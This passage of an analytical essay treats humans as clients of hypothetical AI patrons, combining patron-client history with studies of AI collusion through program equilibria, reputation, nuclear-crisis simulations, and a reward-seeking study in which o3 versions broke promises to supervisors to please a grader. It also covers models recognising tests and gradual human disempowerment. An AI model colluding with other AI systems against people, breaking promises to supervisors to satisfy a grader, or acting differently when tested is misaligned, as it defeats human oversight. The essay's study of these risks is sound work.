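### Many copies and scarce attention

A busy government may have one official covering several small countries, but an AI patron could assign a copy of itself to each client. Each copy could read every report and remember every earlier promise. If the copies shared their records, the patron would never have to start again with someone new, as Moscow did with Kim Il Sung.

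An AI patron might also give a minor client little attention, though because running copies of itself would take chips and electricity it could use for something else. It would also have to combine what the copies learned into a single policy. Humans would still know some things they had never written down or said near a microphone.

In Robert Powell's model, the client has a reason to do little because the patron cannot credibly promise to pay once the client has finished the job. Better observation would not solve this problem, but an AI patron might solve it if its clients could inspect its code and confirm that it would pay. They would have to understand the code and know that the patron could not change it later. The clients would then lose one of their reasons for doing little, although they would gain a patron whose promises they could trust.

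Unequal stakes would remain even if the patron had unlimited attention. A town could depend on a water supply to survive while its patron considered it a trivial expense, but this would help the town only if the patron could not easily take over the supply.

### What an AI would lose if humans failed

Humans would have the kind of leverage that Ngo Dinh Diem had only if an AI patron had a reason to fear the collapse of a human society. It might depend on human work, expect a rival to take over the territory, or care about the people. Without any such reason, it might even welcome a collapse, which would free up land and electricity.

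Human work could stay useful even if AI systems did every job better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of legal work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Economists call this comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI system that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its equipment so that it could use its computing power for something it valued more.

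The argument that trade protects people depends on what the AI system is short of. People need energy to live, but not advanced chips. An AI that was short of energy and could do the maintenance more efficiently than people would have no reason to spend energy keeping them alive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade would then stop protecting humans, and that no cooperation is possible with an AI of unlimited power.

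Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs can trade safely. In their model, a side that attacks while the other is peaceful gains 5,000, two sides that attack each other get 1,000 each, and every completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, trade has earned more than a successful attack. The model values future exchanges as much as present ones, and Salib and Goldstein say that valuing them less would generally just increase the number needed. But if each exchange counts for 99.9 percent of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking yields more. Trade therefore keeps the peace only if the AI is very patient or each exchange is worth more.

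Trade can also make humans useful without giving them much leverage. If one group stopped work to demand better terms, the patron could hire another. Humans who mainly provided ordinary labor would be easier to replace than South Vietnam's government was, unless they could act together.

Human patrons have sometimes supported a failing client partly because they had already spent so much on it. Evidence from current models is mixed on whether an AI patron would do the same. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a business exercise in which it chose a division to fund and later divided another $20 million. The model gave the chosen division an average of $4.65 million when it had done badly, compared with $14.41 million when it had done well. In the original experiment, people responsible for a failing investment tended to put more into it.

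But when two instances of the model discussed the decision as equals, they kept backing the failing choice in 99.2 percent of trials, compared with 46.2 percent when one instance decided and the other only advised. A patron made up of many copies might therefore keep a bad commitment that a single copy would drop. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in a different model, gpt-oss-120B, under any condition tested, but none involved a discussion between copies.

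Sympathy is equally uncertain. Developers train current models to be helpful to people, and an AI patron might keep some real concern for human welfare. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), a study of negotiations between AI agents, shows that such agents can at least respond to expressed emotion. Sellers made steep concessions to buyers instructed to act angry, but those buyers almost never closed a deal. Happy buyers won smaller concessions and closed more deals. A show of distress might therefore get a response from an AI patron without producing any lasting help.

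### Rivals that might agree not to bid

Humans with several AI patrons would face the risk of those patrons acting together, as North Korea's two patrons did in 1956. Unlike Moscow and Beijing, AI systems might also have a way of keeping an agreement with each other.

Suppose two AI patrons each gain 30 a year if neither tries to win over the other's clients. If both make offers, the concessions use up most of the benefit and each gains 10. If just one makes offers, it gains 40 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each patron does better by making offers whatever the other does, so both make them and their clients benefit.

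In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a solution called program equilibrium. Each player hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The simplest such program cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. For the AI patrons, cooperating means not bidding. If both use this program, each gains 30. A patron that secretly prepared a different program would make the other bid and could gain at most 10, so neither has a reason to switch. The human clients would get no competing offers, even though the patrons had met only once and no court could enforce their deal.

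This version is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that two programs following the same rule would defect against each other if one was written in C++ and the other in Python. A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. A theorem in logic shows that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each copy's decision depends on the other's.

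A program can also simulate its opponent, which may in turn simulate the first program, and so on forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that avoid this by occasionally cooperating without simulating. With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the number grows quickly. Agreement among several AI patrons could therefore be harder to reach this way than agreement between two.

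Real AI systems are also much harder to read than these short programs. A modern model's behavior comes from billions of numbers, and nobody can yet prove in general what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models to interpret another agent's code without a formal proof, which is more practical but gives less certainty. Each patron would also have to know that its rival was running the code it had shown and would not replace it later. A patron might refuse to show its code, since a rival could search it for weaknesses.

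Partial information about each other may be enough for AIs to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) varied how much information simple programs could get about each other in a prisoner's dilemma. With more information, they could sustain more cooperation. AI patrons built from the same model might start with some of this information. But the programs could settle on mutual defection even when they could read each other completely.

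AI systems could also cooperate through more familiar methods. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games in which individual and collective interests conflict. Every model defected when it played a game once without a mechanism to support cooperation. The models cooperated most when they had contracts that moved payments between players or a mediator that could act for them. AI patrons with a trusted enforcer might therefore stop bidding for clients without reading each other's code. Without an enforcer, a patron might well break the agreement, and humans could again turn to a rival patron.

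Competition between AI patrons can also endanger their clients. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the ways that groups of AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion would end the patrons' competition for clients, and conflict could put human clients in the middle of a war.

### Reputation among AI systems

An AI patron that feels no shame at breaking a promise might still protect its reputation, because other AI systems could refuse to deal with it. This gives human clients leverage only if those systems learn how the patron treated its clients and expect similar treatment. They might instead consider a broken promise to humans irrelevant to promises among themselves, much as Europeans considered American treatment of Israel irrelevant to American promises to Europe.

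Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a game that resembles a client's public complaint. One agent decides whether to give something up to help another, and the second can then tell everyone what happened. No pair meets twice, so an agent that helps can be helped in return only by others who have heard about it. Cooperation is possible in an endless game if the agents care enough about the future. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, each round must count for at least a quarter as much as the one before.

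Public gossip increased cooperation among the language models, and the group gradually shut out persistent defectors. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning helped others only when a good reputation would benefit them later. This is encouraging for clients because it suggests that a selfish AI system could have reason to treat others well. But every agent in the game could help the others. Human clients with nothing to offer the other AI systems would depend on those systems to punish a patron on their behalf.

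Current models might not do this reliably. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that language models judging reputations tend to be too forgiving to prevent exploitation over the long run. Tewolde and colleagues also found that models cooperated much less with new partners, when they could see only those partners' records, than with a partner they played repeatedly. An AI patron in a small group of systems that dealt with each other constantly would have more reason to worry about its reputation than one among thousands of strangers.

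Reputation could also make a patron harsher. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models often wrote that backing down would damage their credibility. One wrote that if it did, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." A patron that reasoned this way might help a client because it didn't want to look unreliable, or refuse to give in to a client's threat because it didn't want to look weak. The simulation encouraged such arguments, because in some scenarios the models were told that backing down would make allies defect.

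### Threats and bargaining in tests of current models

Payne's crises also provide some evidence of how models might respond to dangerous threats like Syngman Rhee's, although the players were roughly equal rivals rather than patrons and clients. After a player made a nuclear threat or used nuclear weapons, its opponent reduced its own level of force only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. If an AI patron behaved this way, it would be more likely to punish a client for making a threat than to offer it a treaty.

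The same model could behave very differently under different instructions. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one, mostly because it became far more willing to escalate. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found similar instability when they asked eight models for advice on nuclear policy. They asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. The models' choices also changed with the country they were advising. A client could learn little from one such answer about how its patron would act in a crisis.

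The concession condition assumes that the patron compares its losses, but language models have often done this badly in negotiations. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) largely ignored who had the better outside option or more time to wait, and they tended to concede more from a stronger position than from a weaker one. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents correctly identified what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this information to get a better deal. The opening offers strongly influenced the final terms.

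These mistakes might help human clients for a while, since a patron that bargains badly may concede more than it needs to, but more capable systems would probably make fewer of them. The tests also used invented games with little or nothing at stake, and stronger models have since appeared. Most importantly, the models were playing roles researchers had assigned them, whereas an AI patron would pursue its own goals over years and suffer real losses from its mistakes.

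### Factions, graders and the limits of testing

An AI patron that made every decision as a single system would have no competing groups for clients to lobby, unlike the government in Washington. But a patron might consist of many agents with separate tasks, or leave some decisions to human officials. An agent responsible for a client's port might then defend that client's interests, as American officers did for Portugal.

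Developers currently influence AI systems through training, in which an automated grader scores the system's answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader or the people it is supposed to serve. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, then trained copies of each on invented documents. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, while others said the reverse.

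The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

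An AI system that behaves well to satisfy its grader resembles an official who pays more attention to a promotion board than to the public. Humans have influence over the system while they control the grader. An AI patron on which humans depended might no longer have a human grader, and its past good behavior would then be weak evidence of what it would do next. Some models can also recognize a test and adjust their behavior to what the examiner seems to want. This limits what experiments on today's supervised models can show about an AI patron.

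### Losing leverage gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose influence over the main systems of society without any sudden AI takeover. Ordinary incentives could lead companies and governments to hand over one function after another to AI. If humans are the clients, each transfer would weaken their leverage a little by making them easier to replace. There might be no crisis, like the one over the Korean armistice, in which humans could see that they still had something to withhold and bargain with it.

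A patron whose power was growing would also have trouble making a lasting promise. It might offer good terms while it needed human workers, but both sides would know that it could soon do without them. Salib and Goldstein raise the same problem for promises that humans make to AI systems. They oppose giving AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, because a rapid change in power could undermine those promises.

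*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped while AI systems still depended on human work, humans could keep their leverage for much longer. They could also keep it if AI patrons remained evenly matched and none could take over the others' clients without a damaging fight.
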